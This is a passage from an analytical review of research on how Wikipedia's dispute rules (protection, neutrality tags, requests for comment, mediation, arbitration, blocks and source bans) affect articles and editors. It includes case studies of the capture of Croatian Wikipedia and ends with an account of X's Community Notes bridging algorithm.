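They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of where it ended up. Suppose the protected articles' average quality score rises from 2.4 to 2.5 while the unprotected articles' rises from 2.3 to 2.5. Both groups end at the same score, but the protected articles gained 0.1 and the unprotected ones 0.2, so the estimated effect of protection is −0.1. The method assumes that without protection, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

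The effects were small and depended on the article's initial quality. Among the lowest-rated quarter of articles, those protected for a week lost 0.043 standard deviations of quality relative to their counterparts right after the request, but recovered by week 12. Among the highest-rated quarter, a week's protection made no significant difference at first, but by week 12 the protected articles were 0.058 standard deviations ahead, roughly a twentieth of the distance between two of Wikipedia's quality classes. The paper reports a p-value above 0.05 for this gain, which would normally mean it is not statistically significant, so the evidence may be weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The reported p-value could also be a misprint.

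Both results make sense if protection mainly prevents change, because a good article has more to lose from strangers' edits than a poor one, and less to gain. The unprotected articles in the top quarter got worse over the 13 weeks, while the protected ones held steady. In the bottom quarter, the unprotected articles improved more than the protected ones. But longer protection should then have held poor articles back more, which doesn't fit well with the finding that those protected for less than a week were still 0.045 standard deviations behind in week 12. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences between the articles that the matching missed.

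The pattern also varied by topic. Poor articles on geography were still 0.062 standard deviations behind in week 12, while good articles on history and society were ahead by about the same amount. Articles on science and technology showed no significant effect, perhaps because their content is less open to dispute.

The study provides limited evidence about disputes because it covers only semi-protection, which does not stop two established editors from reverting each other. It is a fairly good test of requiring a minimum account age, but Ruprechter and colleagues did not separately estimate the effects of extended confirmed or full protection.

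Administrators may also have noticed signs of trouble that the matching did not capture. If they protected the articles with the worst prospects, the study understates the benefit of protection. And the quality score, like the one Shi and colleagues used, can't show whether the protected text was accurate.

Ruprechter and colleagues summarize earlier studies of how editors react to protection. In their summary, DeDeo found that the start or end of protection rarely had a lasting effect on activity in his 62 heavily edited articles, and Klapper and Reitzig found that affected editors became less active on the talk pages of protected articles and more active elsewhere. The second finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that protecting an article will make people talk, since some apparently leave the dispute instead.

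### Neutrality tags

Editors who think an article is biased can tag it with a banner at the top saying that its neutrality is disputed and directing readers to the talk page. The tag also adds the article to a list of neutrality disputes, where editors who like to fix them can find it. In *Mind Your POV*, Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018) asked whether articles lose their biased language after they are tagged.

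They used an interrupted time series, which measures the trend before an event and checks whether it changes afterwards. With *Y* for the share of an article's words that come from a list of loaded words, *T* for time, and *X* for an indicator that is 0 before the tag and 1 after it, the model is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

The coefficient *β₁* is the trend before the tag, *β₂* is any sudden jump when the tag appears, and *β₃* is the change in the trend afterward. Because a tag stays on the article while people work on it, the researchers expected a gradual effect and estimated *β₃*.

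They examined about 1,700 articles over the 40 versions before the tag and the 40 after it. They left out articles that the tagger went on to edit, since that person may have been planning to rewrite the text anyway. After the tag, the trend in word use turned downward for nine of ten word lists. Over 40 versions, strongly subjective words such as "overkill" became 8.7 percent less common, so an article with 23 of them would lose two. Positive words became 7.7 percent less common, and words that Wikipedia's style manual warns against became 5.4 percent less common.

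The study had no comparison group of similar articles without a tag. Editors presumably add a tag when the language is at its worst, and it might have improved without one. Pavalanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that a tag is necessary. Other researchers had collected the data in early 2013 for a different purpose, and all of the articles still had a tag then, so the sample leaves out disputes that editors had already resolved. An article can also lose its loaded words and still omit a view that reliable sources take seriously.

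The researchers also followed 4,378 editors whose text someone had corrected for neutrality. In their next 40 edits, these editors used fewer words from four of the ten lists, and their use of negative words fell by 13.5 percent. Their use of words from the other six lists, including the words in the style manual, did not change significantly. Discussing the correction on a talk page made little difference. Pavalanathan and colleagues conclude that enforcing neutrality improves articles but mostly does not teach editors to write neutrally. This would fit Greenstein and colleagues' finding that political articles become more moderate mainly because different people write them.

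The contrast between articles and editors is weaker than it sounds, though. For strongly subjective words, the estimated drop was 9.0 percent for editors and 8.7 percent for articles, and for hedging words such as "apparent" it was 3.9 percent for both. The drop in hedging was statistically significant only for articles, which suggests that the estimates for editors are less precise, not necessarily that editors learned less. Wikipedia also doesn't directly notify editors when someone corrects their wording, so many may never have found out.

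### Requests for comment

A request for comment brings outsiders into a dispute, but it produces a formal decision only if one of them volunteers to close it. *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018) is a dataset of 7,316 requests made on English Wikipedia over seven years. Im and three other researchers used it, along with interviews with ten people who often close these discussions, to study how the requests end. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, about 57 percent ended in a formal closure and roughly 10 percent in an informal agreement. The remaining third went stale, meaning a bot took down the notice and nobody stated a result.

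Some requests failed because the person who opened them described the issue unclearly or in a deliberately biased way. Others were about subjects too obscure to interest outsiders, or turned into long quarrels that nobody wanted to read. The researchers trained a model to predict which requests would go stale. It was right 75 percent of the time, and nearly as often when given only the first week of discussion. This is a modest improvement over predicting that every request would be resolved, which would be right about two thirds of the time.

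Because long quarrels are hard to close, an editor may be able to win one without persuading anyone. If Karl is happy with the article as it stands, he gains from a discussion so tedious that no closer will take it on. The study does not show how often editors drag out discussions on purpose. An AI debate has an appointed judge, so it should at least end with a verdict, but the judge may also struggle to follow a long and bad-tempered exchange.

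The study also does not show whether closing a request improves the article. The effect of length suggests that closers may choose the easier disputes. Even if articles with closed requests turned out better, the closure might not be the reason.

### Mediation

Volunteers at the dispute resolution noticeboard reject most of the cases they receive or end them early. *I Beg to Differ* counted 2,520 cases in the noticeboard's archives, of which volunteers marked 237 as successes and 149 as failures. The other 2,134, or 85 percent of the total, received a "general closure", often because the parties had not talked enough beforehand.

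Mediation succeeded in 61 percent of the cases that got a clear result, but in only 9 percent of all cases. Neither figure measures how much mediation helped, because people who agree to it are probably more willing to compromise than people who refuse. Some of those who agreed might have settled the dispute without it.

The researchers also tried to predict from the language of a talk-page dispute whether it would go to mediation. Knowing how rude the comments were barely helped. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.12, a program using ratings of the comments' toxicity scored 0.14, and the best model scored 0.40. Some comments that look hostile out of context, such as a challenge to someone's credentials, may help to resolve a dispute. Editors used "I" and "you" more often in disputes that went to mediation, and hedged their claims and deferred to each other more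 often in disputes that didn't.

References to Wikipedia's policy pages were also more common in disputes that went to mediation. Citing rules may make editors less willing to compromise, though Shi and colleagues found more mentions of policy on the talk pages of better articles. Editors may also cite more rules because a dispute is already hard to settle.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers gathered their two groups of disputes differently. They found the escalated disputes in the noticeboard's archives and the rest by looking for articles with dispute tags, including neutrality tags. The word most strongly associated with avoiding mediation was "npov", Wikipedians' abbreviation for the neutral point of view. People arguing about a neutrality tag will use that word, so the association probably reflects how the researchers found the disputes, and other differences in language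 might too.

### Arbitration

Spanish Wikipedia once had an arbitration committee but abolished it. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Sefidari and Ortega, 2014) reviews all 89 cases that editors brought to the committee in 2007 and 2008. The community elected the committee's seven members and two substitutes, and every member who served was an administrator.

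Administrators were also a party to 78 percent of the disputes, so the committee was often asked to judge its members' colleagues. It dismissed 62 of the 69 cases (90 percent) brought by editors who were not administrators, and accepted 44 percent of the cases brought by administrators. Only about a quarter of the accepted cases ended in favor of the person who had complained. Half of all cases took more than three weeks to close. The community voted to suspend the committee in December 2008 and to dissolve it in April 2009.

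Sefidari and Ortega suggest that a committee that included some ordinary editors might have dismissed fewer complaints and kept the community's trust. This is plausible, but they did not assess whether the complaints had merit. People who are angry about a block may file many hopeless cases, which even a fair committee would reject. The researchers themselves acknowledge that complainants may have misunderstood what the committee was for. The committee's slowness may also have contributed to its end.

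The English committee has lasted much longer. Sefidari and Ortega point out that its members must identify themselves to the Wikimedia Foundation and that it is subject to oversight, which the Spanish committee never was. Two committees are too few to tell whether this is why the English one lasted longer. Its having lasted also doesn't show that its rulings improve articles. Researchers could test that by comparing articles under its sanctions with similar disputed articles, as Ruprechter and colleagues did for protection, but there appears to be no such study.

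### Blocks and revert limits

Administrators use temporary blocks to stop an editor from repeating an offense without driving them away for good. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block, which was for edit warring, personal attacks, harassment or disruptive editing. It included only editors with at least a month of activity and eight comments before the block, to exclude accounts that existed only to cause trouble.

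Within six months, 30 percent of these editors had left, a third of them during the block itself. "Left" here means they stopped commenting on talk pages, so some may have continued to edit articles. Administrators blocked 38.5 percent of the editors again in the same period, though the paper's introduction gives 18 percent without explaining the difference.

Of the editors blocked for more than a day, 30 percent left within a month, compared with 24 percent of those blocked for a day or less. The two groups were about equally likely to offend again. Longer blocks may still have had some deterrent effect, because administrators presumably give them for worse offenses, and the editors who received them might otherwise have reoffended more often.

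Blocked editors who apologized were less likely to offend again, and those who angrily questioned the administrators were more likely to. Editors whose block an administrator shortened on appeal also reoffended less, even though the median reduction was just 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that a sanction works better when the person considers it fair. But administrators usually shorten a block because the editor has admitted fault and convinced them that it won't happen again, so they may simply be choosing editors who were already less likely to reoffend. The researchers describe their results as correlations and call for surveys or experiments.

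The people who reoffended also tended to have long exchanges with a few editors before their first block, while those who reformed had heard from a wider range of people. A persistent feud may therefore be harder to stop with a block than a single outburst, although this finding too is only a correlation.

*The block log* (2025), by Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, analyzes all 20 million blocks on English Wikipedia over two decades and describes how administrators' use of them has changed. He summarizes the results in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026). The number of blocks has risen sharply, mostly because bots now block proxy services, which hide a user's identity, before anyone misuses them. Among the remaining blocks, the share for vandalism has fallen to about a quarter. Blocks have become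 longer on average, and administrators more often give a general reason such as "disruption".

McGrady thinks this is to be expected from an overstretched workforce. English Wikipedia has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, while the number of articles has kept growing. If Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil are right about fairness, vaguer reasons and longer blocks could drive away more people who might have reformed. But McGrady's figures show only a trend and don't measure its effect on editors or articles.

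There appears to be no causal evidence on the three-revert rule. The study of first blocks combines edit warring with other offenses and includes only people whom administrators caught, so it can't show how many reverts the rule prevents. The rule also applies to every article on English Wikipedia, so there are no articles without it to use as a comparison. The stricter limit of one revert would be easier to study, since administrators impose it on some heated pages and not on others. But the number of reverts would be a poor outcome to measure, because it also falls when one side gives up.

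### Newcomers who leave

Strict enforcement can also drive away well-meaning people. Before 2005, nearly 40 percent of new editors were still active a year later, but after 2007 only 12 to 15 percent were. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, attribute part of this drop to measures Wikipedians adopted to cope with rapid growth. Experienced editors had become stricter about what they accepted and had begun using automated tools to reject contributions. The site's rules had also become harder to change, especially for newcomers.

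*Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013), a Governance Across Borders blog post about the study, reports that the proportion of newcomers who made desirable contributions had stayed the same since 2006, but that more of these desirable newcomers were having their work reverted. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that newcomers had become worse.

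This makes it likely that reverts contributed to the loss, but it doesn't show how much, because many other things changed in the same years. For example, Wikipedia had fewer obvious gaps left to fill, which may have given newcomers less to do. McGrady also reports that the number of contributors has been fairly steady since 2010, at about 40,000, so the decline did not continue.

The study of neutrality corrections seems to suggest the opposite. Pavalanathan and colleagues found that editors with fewer than 250 edits became more active after someone corrected their text, and suggest that the attention may have encouraged them. The researchers note that this partly conflicts with earlier work by Halfaker and others, in which reverts discouraged new editors but improved the quality of their later contributions. A correction that rewords a sentence may well discourage editors less than a revert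 that deletes it.

The increase in activity might also be an artifact. The researchers compared the two months before a correction with the two months after it. Someone who joined two weeks before being corrected could edit for only two weeks of the first period, so her activity could appear to rise even if the correction discouraged her.

Losing newcomers can look like an improvement on contested articles. If the simulation by Török and colleagues is right that conflict falls when new editors arrive more slowly, a rule that discourages newcomers could lower an article's controversy score while keeping out someone who would have added a missing source.

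### Ranking the rules by strength of evidence

The table ranks the rules by how well the available studies separate a rule's effect from other causes.

| Rule or practice | Best evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-protection | 24,154 matched pairs of articles, compared before and after | Small gains for good articles and small losses for poor ones |
| Neutrality tags | Trends before and after tagging, with no untagged comparison group | Fewer loaded words |
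| Temporary blocks | Comparisons among 6,026 blocked editors | More departures after longer blocks, but no less reoffending |
| Reverting newcomers | Trends over several years | Probably fewer newcomers who stay |
| Requests for comment | Outcomes of 7,316 requests | A third never resolved |
| Mediation | Outcomes of 2,520 cases | 237 successes and 149 failures |
| Arbitration | 89 cases before one committee | Most complaints dismissed and the committee dissolved |
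| Revert limits | No causal study | Unknown |

Semi-protection is at the top because researchers could compare it with a plausible alternative, not because it does the most good. Requests for comment, the procedure most like AI debate, are in the lower half. In both requests for comment and AI debate, someone outside the dispute weighs the arguments and states a result, but the study of requests for comment measured only whether a request produced a result, not whether the result was right.

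## Cases in which one side prevailed

Most studies of Wikipedia's rules follow a dispute for a few months at most. Over several years, one side can also win by attrition, because the other side's editors give up or administrators remove them, and the winners may be right or wrong.

### How fringe views lost their place on English Wikipedia

In Wikipedia's early years, its article on homeopathy reported what advocates said and what critics said, without taking a side. By 2020, the first line called homeopathy a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, a study in the American Political Science Review, found similar changes in 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He read the opening of each article as it stood at the end of each year and placed it on a five-step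 scale:

1. The article presents the fringe view without criticism.
2. It describes a live dispute, in which some say one thing and others another.
3. It stresses the expertise of the critics but gives the fringe side room to reply.
4. It identifies the mainstream view as the consensus and still gives the other side some space.
5. It states the mainstream view as fact and explains what is wrong with the fringe view.

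Between 2001 and 2020, the articles generally moved down this list, and none moved up. Steinsson chose the articles himself rather than at random, so the result applies to subjects of this kind, not to Wikipedia as a whole.

He attributes the change to which editors stayed. The neutrality policy calls for fair and proportionate coverage, which editors could read in two ways. One camp, which he calls anti-fringe, wanted to rely on strong sources and state their findings as fact. The pro-fringe camp wanted to use a wider range of sources and attribute every contested claim to its source. Larry Sanger, who drafted the policy, had meant something closer to the pro-fringe reading.

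The anti-fringe camp won some important early disputes. In cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, the Arbitration Committee punished editors on both sides for their behavior, but mostly prolific members of the pro-fringe camp. Between 2005 and 2008, experienced editors, many of them from the anti-fringe camp, wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources. These guidelines helped the anti-fringe camp in later disputes.

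Early victories also made later ones easier. Editors who stayed learned the rules, became administrators and took part in the discussions that settled how to apply the policy. They could also share the work of reverting, since the three-revert rule lets five editors who agree make 15 reverts to a page in a day, while a lone opponent can make only three. An opponent who kept going was more likely to break a rule and get blocked.

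Some editors on the losing side kept fighting until administrators banned them. Others left or edited less, and the rest adapted to the new reading of the policy. One editor with about 65,000 edits, who had cut back sharply, blamed unequal treatment by administrators and the number of opponents on contested pages. To check whether this pattern extended beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson looked at votes on how the neutrality policy applies to fringe subjects and tracked what happened to the voters. Those on the pro-fringe side disappeared from Wikipedia at a higher rate.

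A change in who votes can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Steinsson says a proposal usually needs the support of about two thirds of voters. Suppose 60 editors want to ban a source and 40 don't. The proposal fails with 60 percent support. If half the opponents leave, it passes with 75 percent.

Steinsson considers whether newcomers or outside events, such as the 2016 American election, might explain the change instead. He replies that the change began long before 2016, that newcomers have little influence, and that many members of both camps voted the same way for years. This fits the finding by Greenstein and colleagues that political articles became more moderate mostly because different people wrote them. Cause and effect are still hard to separate. Members of the pro-fringe camp might have left because they had already lost the argument among uncommitted editors,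 in which case the articles would have changed even if they had stayed.

The two camps are also broader than their names suggest. Steinsson counts liberals in the anti-fringe camp and supporters of conservatism in the other, but a conservative who objects to how Wikipedia treats a newspaper may have no sympathy for homeopathy. Because he studied only subjects linked to fringe views, he can't show whether the same process drove out people with reasonable objections.

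### How a nationalist group captured Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia has the same core content policies as the English edition, but there the side that wore down its opponents was promoting falsehoods. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. One example is the article on Jasenovac, a camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known deniers as much weight as those of professional historians, all in what looked like a balanced article.

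*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines why this happened to Croatian Wikipedia and not to the Serbian edition. Both editions began in 2003, in closely related languages, and each had a large audience and covered a national history that nationalists wanted to rewrite. The researchers interviewed 15 people, including editors of both editions and volunteers who work across many editions, and found several differences in how the two were run.

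| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Path to power | Personal ties to the leading administrators | Early on, a month of editing to become an administrator |
| Removing administrators | No written procedure as late as June 2021 | Written rules for votes to appoint and remove them |
| Blocking editors | No adopted policy as late as October 2022 | A detailed policy that blocks are for preventing damage, not for punishment |
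| Outside scrutiny | Few partnerships or outreach projects | An active local nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia |
| Editors' politics | One like-minded group in control | About half liberal and half right-wing, by one editor's estimate |

The trouble in the Croatian edition began when its founders became less active between 2005 and 2007 and a second generation of administrators took over. The most important post was bureaucrat, because bureaucrats appoint administrators. Serbian Wikipedia's founders gave this post to anyone who stayed for two months. On Croatian Wikipedia, the leader of the new group was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat, so newcomers could be promoted only with his approval.

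The group then gained control over the people who were supposed to catch cheating. Checkusers are editors who can see technical data, such as IP addresses, that may reveal when one person is using several accounts. According to a volunteer whom Kharazian and colleagues interviewed, a second leading administrator got two allies appointed as checkusers, and one of them eventually fabricated data to clear himself. Members of the group also used fake accounts to rig administrator elections. Serbian Wikipedia made this harder by requiring voters to have an account that had been active for at least three months and a certain number of recent edits.

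Once the group held the posts, it made decisions in private chats and presented them on the site as settled. Its members blocked critics freely. One editor recalled that an administrator had cited a rule against hate speech when blocking someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Other editors left because of the hostility, so fewer people remained to notice bad edits or vote against the group.

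### Outside intervention in Croatia and Serbia

Editors had complained about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007. In 2013 they opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, a site where people from all language editions discuss common problems, but the group kept control. A later request succeeded in November 2020, when the community banned a leading administrator, Kubura, from all Wikimedia sites. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) quotes a participant who said Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts. The Record's *Wikimedia Bans Admin of Wikipedia Croatia for Pushing Radical Right Agendas* reports that he used them to manipulate discussions and elections. New administrators took over, and editors who had left began to return and rewrite articles.

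Outsiders can judge fake accounts more easily than Croatian history, which may be why the second request succeeded after the first had failed. If so, the group might have lasted longer by following the rules on accounts.

In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published a report on the case by an anonymous outside expert. He partly blamed the decision to have separate editions for Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, which are mutually intelligible. Editors could sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost the people most likely to object. He recommended that the editions choose administrators together and consider merging. A Foundation official told Smallbones that the organization had not adequately understood the risks of separate editions.

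The split can't be the whole explanation, because Serbian Wikipedia was separate too, but it is uncertain which of the other differences mattered most. Serbian Wikipedia had more active editors, about 318 a month compared with Croatian Wikipedia's 181. Giving power to anyone who stays a month could have helped a patient group of nationalists, so Serbian Wikipedia's openness probably worked only because it also had rules for removing administrators, and people with differing politics who could enforce those rules. Kharazian and colleagues conducted their interviews in English, and two former Croatian administrators who were said to have played key roles did not respond to the researchers.

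More recent events make Serbian Wikipedia look less like a success. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. Serbian magazines had already accused the edition of nationalist revisionism about the Yugoslav Wars and of favoring the government in its coverage of anti-corruption protests.

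The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. Many news outlets interpreted them as action against an ultranationalist group, but an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six people banned had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government. Three other administrators gave up their powers soon afterward, in an edition with about 704,000 articles and only ten active administrators. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation stopped a capture or removed people who were helping to prevent one.

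### Holocaust history in Poland

English Wikipedia has many more editors and more developed rules than either of these editions, but historians have accused it of a similar failure on a narrower subject. Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, wrote that a committed group of editors had spent a decade promoting a version of history favored by right-wing Polish nationalists. In Chapman University's *Research Reveals Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), Grabowski says that articles minimized Polish antisemitism and exaggerated both how much Poles did to save Jews and how much Jews collaborated with the Nazis.

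Editors named in the essay denied distorting history and accused the two historians of misrepresenting their edits. Nathan TeBlunthuis, who reviewed the essay for The Signpost, accepted its central claim that English Wikipedia had been systematically misleading on the subject.

The Arbitration Committee opened a case in March 2023 in response to the essay. According to *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* (Bri, 2023), the committee stressed that it was reviewing only how editors had behaved, and declined to decide which account of the history was right or whether the essay's factual claims were accurate. In May it banned three editors from the topic, the news agency JTA reported. The Signpost adds that the committee forbade some editors to interact with each other, and considered a site-wide ban but did not adopt it.

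These penalties neither confirm nor refute the historians' charges, since an editor's behavior does not show whether the article they defend is accurate. The committee did rule on one question close to content when it confirmed, according to Wikipedia's article on the committee, that manipulating sources is a matter of conduct. Arbitrators can therefore punish an editor who cites a book for something it does not say, without deciding what happened in Poland.

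According to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard, the committee also asked the Wikimedia Foundation for a white paper on good practice for researchers who write about Wikipedia's editors. A change in January 2024 probably affected the articles more. It put Polish history during the war and the history of Jews in Poland under a "reliable source consensus-required restriction", in the noticeboard's wording. Once someone removes a source that is not a scholarly publication or the work of a reputable institution, nobody may restore it until editors agree that it belongs.

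This favors editors who want to remove a weak source. It should help against a group that relies on partisan websites. It helps less against a group that misuses scholarly books, because other editors still have to find and read the books.

### The Israel-Palestine articles

The Arbitration Committee went further in its fifth case on Israel and Palestine, which ended in January 2025. It banned eight editors from the subject, including people from both sides. It also created a penalty that lets an editor make no more than a third of their edits on the subject in any 30-day period. This makes it harder to win through stamina. If Ruth can spend every evening on one article and Karl has an hour a week, the limit narrows the gap between them without anyone deciding who is right.

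In March 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism and supports Israel, published the report *Editing for Hate*, which accused at least 30 editors of working together to add anti-Israel and antisemitic bias to articles. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions.

The ADL had an interest in the dispute beyond its general support for Israel, because in 2024 Wikipedia's editors had rated it generally unreliable as a source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. That is a reason to want independent evidence for its charges, though it doesn't make them false. Editors who share an interest and an outlook often work on the same pages and support each other in discussions without arranging it, so joint activity is weak evidence of coordination.

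*Damage Done*, a 2026 follow-up to *Editing for Hate*, repeats the ADL's complaint, asserting that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. Arbitration does have a real limit here, since banning an editor leaves her text in place until somebody changes it. This doesn't show that the text is biased. Independent historians could test for bias by comparing a random sample of the banned editors' text with similar passages by other editors, without knowing who wrote which.

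### Winning by deciding which sources count

Articles must reflect what reliable sources report, so a group that gets its opponents' sources ruled unreliable can settle many later disputes in its favor. In 2017, English Wikipedia's editors voted to stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact. They banned 38 more sources in the next four years, according to Steinsson. Earlier attempts to ban some of these sources had failed, and Steinsson thinks the later attempts succeeded because many of the editors who had blocked the earlier ones were gone.

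Editors can decide whether a source is reliable after little discussion, as they did with the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American online newspaper. *Reliable Sources*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger TracingWoodgrains, describes three short discussions among a dozen or so editors. One editor cited two articles by the fact-checking site Snopes, but most simply gave their opinions. Editors have since treated the newspaper as generally unreliable and can remove citations to it without debating each one. The essay says that David Gerard, a longtime administrator, did this across dozens of articles within minutes.

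TracingWoodgrains admits to having strong opinions about Gerard and not being a disinterested observer. Gerard declined to comment, saying it would not be a productive use of his time. But the essay quotes his general position that editors should cite a reliable source if one has covered the matter, and that if none has, "the real world didn't care."

Without a list of unreliable sources, editors would have to argue over the same outlet on every article, and the side with more free time could wear the other down. The Croatian administrators relied on biased and unreliable sources, so a strictly enforced list might have stopped some of what they did. But a mistaken rating affects thousands of articles at once.

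The earlier example of Ruth and Karl's search for sources shows how large the effect can be. If each has an 80 percent chance of finding a source that exists, the article is wrong 18 percent of the time, and the errors favor the two sides equally. Suppose editors have ruled out half of the sources Karl finds, even though the excluded sources are sound. His chance of finding a usable source falls to 40 percent, the article is wrong 34 percent of the time, and about four in five of the errors favor Ruth. If the excluded sources are false, ruling them out makes the article better. Whether exclusion helps therefore depends largely on whether editors rate an outlet by its record of errors or by whether they like its politics.

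### Larry Sanger's ban

Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, has long objected to how editors interpret the neutrality policy he drafted. In 2026 he tried to start a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity and recruit his followers to help change the rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. In June, editors banned him for canvassing (selectively inviting people likely to take one's side) and for not being there to build an encyclopedia.

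In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, a Wikipedia editor for 25 years, defends the ban. She writes that inviting supporters from outside can rig a discussion and makes it hard for other editors to see who is taking part and why, though starting the group was not an offense. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, said in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for Canvassing* that they had warned Sanger about similar behavior two months earlier.

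Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court" and said that a mob had ousted him. He had some grounds for complaining about the procedure, because discussions of bans should stay open for at least 72 hours and someone banned him before then. An administrator then briefly lifted the ban, and it took effect again once the 72 hours were up. 404 Media reports a clear consensus that he had broken the rules, so the early ban probably did not change the result.

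If people could bring in their followers, disputes would go to whoever had the largest audience, and the Croatian elections show what happens when someone can manufacture votes. But the rule against canvassing protects the judgment of the people who already take part. If Steinsson is right that one camp has mostly left, that camp's views will be underrepresented even in a perfectly conducted discussion, and there are few permitted ways to bring its members back.

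### Why attrition sometimes favored the truth

The editors who prevailed on fringe subjects and the Croatian nationalists both gained power partly because they had more experience and more allies in important posts, and partly because their opponents left or lost the right to edit. Fighting stops whether editors have corrected an article or a group has captured it, so a calm article could be either.

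One difference was whether outside evidence could count against the winners. On English Wikipedia, the anti-fringe camp won by tying articles more closely to scientific publications, which its members did not control. If researchers had found good evidence for homeopathy, editors could have cited it against the camp. The Croatian administrators gave deniers the same standing as historians, so better scholarship could not defeat their side.

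Another difference was whether the losers could appeal to people the winners had not chosen. English Wikipedia has hundreds of active administrators and elects its arbitrators by secret ballot. On Croatian Wikipedia, the same small group controlled appointments, blocks and investigations, so critics had to look for help outside the edition, which took them more than a decade to get.

If Grabowski and Klein are right, such safeguards are not enough on subjects that few editors know well. A rule against misusing sources only works if someone reads the sources. The Polish articles had a large community, an elected committee and a strong sourcing policy, but the 2023 case was opened only after two outside historians prompted it with an essay. Gustafson writes in Techdirt that many of the most popular articles are in good shape, but that less prominent ones don't consistently get close attention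 from editors.

These explanations rest on a handful of well-known cases, which may not be typical. They also depend on being able to tell who was right. Medical trials can settle whether homeopathy works, and historians have extensive evidence about Jasenovac. But when editors decide which newspapers are reliable or whether a politician deserves a contested label, critics often can't point to an independent standard that both sides accept. That makes it much harder to know whether the people who left were wrong.

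## Agreement across political sides as a decision rule: Community Notes

When no outside standard satisfies both sides, one alternative is to accept only what both sides accept. Community Notes, a fact-checking program on the social network X, roughly follows this rule. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

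The program began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note appeared if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) explains that people tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other, so a side with enough raters could get its notes displayed. X switched to the current kind of rule on 28 February 2022.

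### How the model discounts one-sided support

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. An algorithm infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone, counting Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It predicts the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *iᵤ* is the rater's leniency and *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness. *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis with zero in the middle. Their product raises the prediction if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm fits these values to all the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values.

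The algorithm learns the axis from the ratings, without anyone defining it in advance. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the axis is whatever difference between people best explains how their ratings vary. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the model can fit those ratings by moving the note along the axis. If both camps like it, no position on the axis fits, so the model raises the note's helpfulness score. X uses that score to decide which notes to publish.

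Suppose 90 raters are at 1 on the axis and 10 are at −1, nobody is unusually lenient or strict, and the general average is 0.3. Every rater rates each of two notes as Helpful or Not Helpful.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | *iₙ* | *fₙ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| One-sided note | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.25 | 0.45 |

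For the one-sided note, the model has to predict 1 for the larger camp and 0.1 for the smaller one. If we ignore the penalty, 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.1, which gives the values in the table. The sizes of the camps don't affect these values. With a threshold of 0.40, the broad note appears and the one-sided note doesn't, whereas the old 84 percent rule would have shown only the one-sided note.

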